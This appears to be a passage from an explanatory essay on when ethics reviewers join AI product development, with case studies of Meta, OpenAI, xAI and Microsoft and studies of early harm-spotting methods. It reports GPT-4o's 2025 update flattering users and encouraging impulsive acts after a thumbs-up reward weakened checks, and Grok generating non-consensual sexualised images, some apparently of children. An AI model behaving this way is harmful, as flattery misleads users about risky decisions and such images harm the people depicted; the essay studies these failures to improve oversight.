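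Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. The order covers only New Mexico. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the company has no deadline for introducing the measures and plans to appeal. Torrez expects the appeal to last "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The five-year compliance period will pause during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

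The court's remedy resembles what ethics reviewers get when companies bring them in late. It restricts what the chatbots may say but doesn't change what Meta built them to do. Biedscheid was equally cautious about the social networks. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, had testified that Meta could choose different goals for its recommendations, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over a longer period. An ethics reviewer at the imaginary chatbot company would want similar changes.

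The judge refused to order any redesign of the algorithms. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). He also thought such an order would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech and with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He added that restricting infinite scroll and autoplay at one company but not its rivals could damage that company unreasonably, and that legislators or regulators should deal with features used across the industry. These obstacles to a court order don't apply to a product manager choosing a target at the start of a project.

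### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Engineers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

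A week after the release, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It is unusually useful because it describes how two kinds of evidence conflicted before launch.

OpenAI combines many small training changes in each update, after staff test them separately. This update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change was a new reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

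Staff then ran automated tests of the combined model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the model at length, in sessions that staff call "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

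OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' judgment. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't name who made the decision.

The favourable numbers were probably accurate, but they measured whether users liked the replies, not whether the replies helped them. Suppose a user tells the chatbot about a plan to resign and put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A flattering reply that praised the user's courage would get a thumbs-up, while the user might mark down an honest reply that raised the risks. An A/B test would record the flattering reply as an improvement and wouldn't track what happened to the savings.

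OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published guide to how its models should behave discourages it. Researchers there were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of this work had become part of the checks before launch, and none of those checks measured sycophancy.

The formal safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although staff also checked how the model answered questions about topics such as suicide and health. Tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress and did not usually stop a release. A doubt about the model's personality could therefore reach people with the power to act on it, but it carried less weight than a failed safety test.

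OpenAI's account doesn't mention lawyers or compliance staff, so outsiders can't tell whether they took part. The doubts it describes came from model designers, and whoever overruled them relied on product metrics. The testers' warning came late, after the company had chosen the reward signals and trained the model, but OpenAI could still have kept the old version instead of launching the new one. It restored the old version a few days after launch. The decision to launch explains the result better than the timing of the warning does, and that decision was easier to make because OpenAI had not listed sycophancy as a reason to stop a release.

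The company then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying a new version early.

A rule like this would have given the doubtful testers a much stronger position in April 2025, but it doesn't specify how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides if they disagree. OpenAI wrote the account itself, so outsiders can't check whether anyone had raised the problem more forcefully than "slightly off" suggests. But a company trying only to protect its image would probably have left the testers out, because without them the episode would look like an unforeseeable accident.

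OpenAI was able to undo this launch within days because it still had the earlier model. A company that releases a new kind of product has no earlier version to restore, so it can undo the launch only by withdrawing the product.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk, which owned the social network X at the time of this case. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the network with Grok, without the consent of the people in them. Users soon began asking Grok to show women, and sometimes girls, in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted many of the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

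The company had good reason to expect this. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. In August 2025, xAI itself had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and *The Verge* reported that it made topless clips of Taylor Swift for a journalist who had not asked for nudity.

Much less is known about xAI's internal review than about Meta's or OpenAI's. Most of what is known comes from former staff and other people who spoke to journalists anonymously. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff shortly before the scandal about restrictions on the image generator, and that several safety staff had recently left. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made.

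On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also made it a paid feature. Five days later, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards found that it still produced some sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the person had not consented. By the end of January, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations.

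A legal reviewer would have had many grounds to object before the launch. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and since May 2025 US federal law has made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A picture of an adult in a bikini might fall outside such laws, but nobody could expect users to request only pictures like that. Ethics staff elsewhere have said that legal risk is their best argument, but at xAI either nobody with authority made that argument or it failed.

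This makes delegation to compliance the least likely explanation. Even a timid compliance office that asked only whether the feature was lawful would have had grounds to delay it. Lateness is also a weak explanation, because the company had seen a similar problem four months earlier. An executive preference for fewer restrictions fits the press reports best. But no published message or meeting record confirms who approved the editing button, so this conclusion is weaker than the one about teenagers' access to Meta's companions.

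Partly because of the scandal, European legislators amended the AI Act in 2026 to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Releasing such a tool in the EU is now a compliance question, and a lawyer who wants to stop it can cite a specific prohibition. But the ban came almost a year after the product, too late to help the people in the January pictures.

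### A synthetic voice that Microsoft restricted

Reviews that prevent a scandal rarely lead to court filings, so the evidence for them usually comes from the company. Microsoft has described in some detail its review of Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates a synthetic voice from recordings of a real speaker. A business can use it to give an audiobook or a telephone service a recognisable voice, but a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone.

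In a 2022 post, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained that the company had put the service through its review for "sensitive uses", a compulsory process for products that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. The reviewers chose to add safeguards rather than recommend dropping the product. Microsoft restricted the service to customers whose plans it had approved, and published rules on what they could do with it. The speaker also has to record a statement of consent, which Microsoft compares with the recordings used to build the voice.

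Microsoft made the service generally available in early 2021 with access restricted in this way. The review came before the wide release, although a few large customers had already used the service in a trial. At that stage the company could still choose its customers. If thousands of people had already been cloning voices freely, Microsoft would have had to take the product away from them.

The review raised much the same ethical question as the Grok case, which is what a company owes to a real person whose likeness somebody else wants to use. Microsoft chose to ask the person, while X's editing button let users alter photographs of people who hadn't been asked and might not even have known that Grok existed.

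The comparison doesn't prove that Microsoft's review process made the difference. Microsoft was selling to businesses, which will tolerate an application form and a contract that would put off the members of the public X was trying to attract. Microsoft also had less to lose from restricting a specialised service than xAI had from restricting a feature that huge numbers of people were using. And Crampton, who was responsible for the process, had good reason to choose an example that showed it working. Her post is good evidence of what Microsoft required of its customers, but it can't show how many voices people would have stolen without those requirements.

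Even so, the case is a counterexample to the common objection that ethics reviewers can only delay or block a product. Businesses could still buy synthetic voices, but they had to show that the speaker had agreed, which an honest customer could do fairly easily. The decision was also made through an ordinary procedure that had authority, so it did not depend on a tester persuading a colleague that something felt wrong.

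### Why scandals cannot show how common the problem is

This section includes the cases at Meta, OpenAI and xAI because they went wrong in public. They help explain how a failure can happen, but using them to estimate how often failures happen would be a mistake, which social scientists call selecting on the outcome.

Suppose technology companies launch 1,000 AI products in a year, and ethics staff first see 800 of them late and 200 early. Suppose also that timing makes no difference, and 2% of each group end in scandal. There will be 16 scandals after late review and four after early review. Late review precedes 80% of the scandals only because 80% of all the products got late review. A journalist who investigates only the 20 scandals may wrongly conclude that lateness causes them, because the investigation leaves out the 784 products that got late review and caused no scandal.

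Now suppose that late review does double the risk, from 2% to 4%. The 800 products reviewed late then produce 32 scandals and the 200 reviewed early still produce four, so 89% of scandals follow late review. From the scandals alone, the journalist could hardly tell this year from the previous one, and would also need to look at the launches that nobody wrote about.

The way these records become public also skews the evidence. New Mexico's lawyers searched Meta's messages for warnings that executives had ignored, because such messages help to win lawsuits. If nobody asked an ethical question before a launch, there would be no such messages to find. Well-documented scandals therefore probably overrepresent failures in which an executive overruled a warning, compared with those in which nobody raised a concern because they were occupied with other work. The interviews with ethics staff, who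 often described being consulted late or not at all, may give a better idea of failures where no warning was given.

Harms are also more likely to become scandals when a reporter can show them to readers. A single picture from Grok or line from Meta's rulebook was enough for a headline. If the imaginary chatbot company's heaviest users slowly became lonelier, each conversation would still look friendly, and the product might never appear in a study of failed launches. Outsiders hear about successful reviews mainly when a company wants credit for them, so a product that staff abandoned after a difficult meeting may leave no public trace.

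The cases can still disprove claims that are too general. An ethicist had approved Meta's rulebook, so critics can't blame every harmful product on the absence of ethicists from the review. The objections of Meta's safety staff also cast doubt on the claim that an earlier warning would have been enough. Defenders of the industry who say that such harms only become visible after release have to account for what OpenAI's testers noticed before it.

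To find out how common these failures are, a researcher would have to choose the launches before knowing how they turned out. A regulator could, for instance, require several companies to keep the review file for every tenth product they release, including the date of each concern and the name of the person who made the decision. Someone could then examine all the files two years later. The sample would include harmless launches and ones where the warning proved mistaken. Nobody has published such a study of AI products.

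## Whether earlier involvement improves the product

Earlier involvement improves a product only if someone notices a harm the team would have missed, the team changes the design, and the change leaves users better off.

Each step can fail. An engineer at the imaginary chatbot company might notice in the first week that rewarding long conversations could cost people sleep, and the team might carry on anyway. Or the team might retrain the chatbot to say goodnight, but its users might stay up talking to a rival's chatbot instead. Researchers have run experiments on the first step, noticing a problem. They have studied the second, changing the product, mostly by asking people what they changed. No trial of early ethics review for AI products appears to have measured the third, whether the change helps users.

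### Alternatives to a late compliance review

A company can combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | How it works | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | An ethicist or responsible AI specialist works in the product team from the start | Usually the product manager |
| Impact assessment at the idea stage | The team writes down whom the product may harm before it gets a budget | Whoever controls the budget |
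| Launch review with a veto | Reviewers outside the team can stop a release | The reviewers, unless an executive can overrule them |
| Shared performance targets | The product manager's appraisal depends partly on reducing harm | The product manager |
| Professional licensing | Engineers need a licence to build commercial AI products | A professional body sets the rules, and engineers can refuse to break them |

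An embedded ethicist can hear about a bad target before anyone has labelled the data, but attending meetings may achieve little. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation's governance staff coached data scientists, attended some project meetings and supplied templates and training. In those project meetings, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about a project's risks, the data scientist immediately said it had none.

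One team at the same organisation was meant to do its impact assessment early, but it filled in the templates after doing the work, only to show clients that it had complied. A company could prevent this by refusing to fund a project until someone has read the assessment. The observations come from a single organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings, so they relied on notes. But they watched people at work, which few studies in this field have done.

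A veto gives reviewers authority but does not involve them earlier, although Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams that expect a review may prepare for it early.

Shared targets would give the product manager a personal reason to act, but they are the least studied of these arrangements. The closest evidence is that some practitioners now have documentation among their performance targets, which rewards them for writing about a model rather than improving it. The chatbot company could instead base part of the manager's bonus on how many users say, a week after a conversation, that they were glad they had it. The manager might then be tempted to ask only contented users, so someone outside the team would have to run the survey.

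### Licensing AI engineers

Licensing would move some authority out of the company. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes requiring AI engineers to train, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards, as doctors do. The profession would write and enforce the standards for each field. An engineer who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose the right to practise.

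Sharma's main example is the rush to build AI tools for Covid-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Later studies found that developers had made basic errors in training or testing the tools and that none of the tools were ready for patients, although hospitals had already begun using them. Sharma argues that such errors would be malpractice in a licensed profession.

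A licence could help engineers who recognise a harm but lack the power to prevent it, a common complaint in the Manchester interviews. An engineer could refuse to skip a test, and the employer could not easily find another engineer willing to skip it, because that engineer would have a licence to lose too. However, Sharma's argument is a legal one and offers no trial of licensing for AI engineers.

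Licensing engineers would also work better for some faults than others. Engineers can agree that testing a medical tool on its own training data is wrong. They would find it much harder to agree on how long a lonely adult should talk to a chatbot, and the manager who made time spent chatting the target would not need a licence. Designers, writers and lawyers now also build AI applications by writing instructions for an existing model, so a rule for engineers would miss some of the people making these choices. And once a profession's standards become compulsory, whether an engineer has met them is a compliance question, which a cautious engineer could answer as narrowly as a cautious lawyer would.

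### Experiments on noticing harms

The best-designed experiments test whether people can learn to spot more potential harms. Farsight is a tool that appears beside the window where someone writes a prompt, the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. It shows news reports about similar products that went wrong. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them.

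In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested the tool of the same name with 42 Google employees, most of them software engineers and product managers. Participants first listed the possible harms of an e-mail summariser without help. They then examined a filter for toxic text, using Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on existing methods. The researchers assigned these aids at random, subject to people's availability. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

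People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide hardly changed. So people seem to have learned something from the tool that they could use without it. They took the final test straight afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Seven raters judged the additional harms to be no more likely or severe than the earlier ones, but they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. When they rated how likely a wrong summary was to damage a journalist's reputation, one rater gave the lowest score on a four-point scale and another gave the highest. The ratings are therefore poor evidence on whether people found more important harms or only a larger number of them.

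The change in how participants thought is more interesting for a company that tends to treat ethical questions as compliance questions. At first, most looked for ways the software could malfunction. Later, more of them started by asking who would use it and for what. One participant described moving from "protecting the AI company" to considering its users.

The Farsight study did not measure whether anyone changed a design. Some participants volunteered ways to reduce harms, such as letting people appeal when the filter removed their posts, but the tool did not help them with this. One participant felt anxious about harms they could do little to stop. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota", and that learning about harms without a remedy might use it up.

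### Stories for people who think ethics is not their concern

The Google employees had volunteered, and volunteers may already care about the subject. To reach people who didn't already care about it, Nahar and colleagues advertised a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models, without stressing ethics, and screened out applicants who showed a strong interest in responsible AI. A few people committed to responsible AI still passed the screening.

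They then used a language model to write "sticky stories", which describe a surprising and serious harm from the participant's own product. In one example of the method, maintenance software detects little use of a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The only employee who depends on the lift is then trapped inside for hours.

The 29 participants completed one section of a fairness assessment without any stories, then another with either sticky stories or plainer ones of similar length. The plain-story group took about as long on both sections, 7.5 minutes and then 8.3, while the sticky-story group went from 5.4 minutes to 16.6. The sticky-story group also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the plain-story group. Practice can't easily explain that difference, because both groups had done the first section without stories.

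The extra time people spent is a doubtful measure of how much they thought, because it includes reading time and they could ask for more stories. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories. The new categories are better evidence that people considered something they had missed. But the method selects stories for severity and surprise, so a team might focus on a freak accident and neglect a mild harm that affects thousands of users. At the chatbot company, a story about a user who stays awake for three days would be more memorable than one about many users who each lose half an hour's sleep.

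Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or tightening the checks on labels. None of the three who had read plain stories reported a specific change to a product. This is very weak evidence about design, because most people did not answer and nobody inspected the products of those who did.

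### Stanford's review before funding

Neither experiment gave anyone the power to require a change. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review came closer by making funding for AI research conditional on an early review, but it reviewed research proposals, not commercial products.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the review worked. Researchers applying for a grant wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society and how they would address these in the design. The funding programme first chose proposals on their merits. At least two academics from different fields then read each one, and the panel could ask for a reply or a meeting. The programme released no money until the review was complete, though it kept the final decision.

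One team proposed building AI tutors that learned to keep students engaged over the long term, which raised a problem much like the chatbot's. The panel pointed out that such a system might do best by concentrating on students who were likely to stay and neglecting those at risk of dropping out. The researchers, who had not yet built the system, agreed to test it with different groups of students and to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

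In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 of them for smaller grants. For 26 of those 35, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. Stanford CASBS's *Ethics Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true figure could be well below half or well above it.

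Interviews with 16 of the researchers produced a more modest result. Four could name a concrete change, and one of them had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six expected the review to influence work that had barely begun. Five saw no effect. The last said the review, though it took place before funding, came too late to make a difference because the panel's concerns were about data collection and the researcher had already collected the data.

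The study had no comparison group that went without the review, and the researchers had not recorded applicants' attitudes beforehand. Some applicants said they had applied partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. Some of the promised mitigations were also weak. For a project on sensing stress at work, the panel accepted a promise to explain the technology's privacy protections in every resulting paper, but this would not stop an employer from using the technology to watch its staff.

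The review has continued, and by late 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research money, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) submission to the National Science Foundation. This shows that academics will put up with such a process, but it provides little evidence about whether their work does less harm.

A company could copy the mechanism by withholding something a project needs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest staff posts, and computing power would also work for an AI product. It is harder to predict what would happen in a serious dispute, because the Stanford panel eventually supported all 41 projects from its first year, and the funders never had to deal with a researcher who refused to change a promising design. At a company, the teams on the most valuable projects would probably be the most determined to refuse.

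### A trial inside a company

Deng and colleagues found very few controlled experiments, and they want researchers to evaluate responsible AI methods inside real company workflows. Technology companies are well placed to do this because they already run A/B tests.

A company planning 100 new AI features could choose 50 at random for an ethics review at the idea stage and give the other 50 its usual review before launch. It would record every concern and design change, then follow the users after launch. Scandals would be a poor outcome to count because, if 2% of features caused one, each group would have about one, and chance could easily make either group look worse. A survey of users' sleep or loneliness would give thousands of answers to compare, although the company would still have to allow for differences between the features. No company appears to have published a trial like this in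 2025 or 2026.

### The claim that late fixes cost 100 times more

Software engineers have long said that a mistake costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than during design. If that were generally true, an early ethics review that prevented one serious fault would pay for itself.

The figure is poorly sourced. Many articles credit it to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In notes called *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit traced the citation to a popular textbook by Roger Pressman, which cites course notes from 1981. The institute was a corporate training programme, not a research body. A 2006 web article stated that the institute "has reported" the figures, in a sentence that didn't match the article's own chart. Other writers copied the sentence, some in academic papers.

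A better source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which used project data from IBM, Bell Labs and other companies. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that nearly every citation they checked led back to that book or to related work by Boehm. The book's data came from the 1970s, when some programmers still used punch cards, and even then the increase was smaller for small projects.

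Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the time they spent on each task. A mistake in the design typically took 11 minutes to resolve in a design review and 13 in system testing. A mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes in an early review and 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. A delay made a clear difference in only one comparison. Mistakes made in planning took 8 minutes to resolve in an early review and 24 when developers found them while testing individual units of code.

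These projects were mostly small, with a median of six people working for about two months. All of them used the same development method, which includes frequent checks, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. Most importantly, the data stop before release, and the 100-fold claim is about what happens afterwards. Staff at IBM and Toshiba have reported ratios above 100 for large projects after delivery, but have not published the underlying figures. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, which covers 7,000 defects, also dismisses claims of such enormous increases as folklore.

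Developers in these projects agreed that the defects were wrong and usually resolved them in minutes, so this research does not show that ethical faults are easy to fix late. Retraining the chatbot on a new target would take far longer than correcting a misleading notice, and the company's managers would first have to agree that the old target was a mistake.

The size of the fault may therefore matter more than the delay. Hillel Wayne, a software writer, took a similar view of ordinary bugs in the newsletter Computer Things (2021), tentatively concluding that the most expensive ones tend to be design problems, such as features that interfere with each other. If so, a company has a reason to discuss the chatbot's purpose early, but no reason to expect any particular saving. Repair costs also don't include the harm to users. Even if the company could change its target for free after a year,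 some people would already have been losing sleep for that year.

### Whether early review slows useful products

Early review takes time, and much of it will go to ideas that never become products. Suppose the chatbot company considers 20 ideas a year and launches four. Reviewing every idea for two weeks takes 40 weeks of staff time, while reviewing only the four launches takes eight. If the extra 32 weeks of review prevent only one ten-week redesign, the company has lost time overall.

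A lighter review changes the result. One Stanford researcher described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology. At two hours each, reviewing all 20 ideas would take about a week of one team member's time, or a few weeks of combined staff time if several colleagues took part. The company could then spend longer on the few that looked serious. The Stanford panel did something similar when it let 25 of the 35 smaller proposals through without asking for a reply.

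Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the Stanford review again. Michael Bernstein, who helped create the review, had expected complaints about "red tape", he said in Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. But 37% of researchers whose proposals had passed without further discussion would do it again only if they had to, and nearly all the interviewees said they would not have time for a much heavier process.

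Delay also harms the public, but only if the product works. A companion chatbot that would comfort bereaved users can't help them while a committee reviews it. Developers of the Covid-19 tools had about as strong a reason to hurry as anyone could, and hospitals still received software that was not ready for patients.

### Whether embedded staff adopt the team's goals

An ethicist who works with the chatbot team every day, and whose performance review the product manager writes, may come to treat time spent using the chatbot as a sensible measure of success. Working with the team for a long time would help the ethicist spot problems early, but would also make some of them look normal. The experiments lasted an hour or two, far too short to detect this change in judgment.

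Moving ethicists out of product teams would not guarantee their independence, however. The privacy staff in Ari Waldman's account worked far from product decisions and still ended up supporting data collection. Ethicists outside the team might be just as compliant as those inside it, and less well informed.

Stanford's reviewers had more protection. They did not work on the projects, their first comments were anonymous, and the panel's chairs handled any later argument so that colleagues would not fall out. The arrangement also had a drawback, because Bernstein and colleagues wanted the panellists to coach researchers but found that they tended to judge the proposals like academic referees.

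A company could have the embedded ethicist help the team find and fix problems, and have somebody outside the team decide whether the remaining ones should stop a release. The ethicist would need the right to take disagreements directly to that person, and would need to report to someone other than the manager whose launch is at stake.
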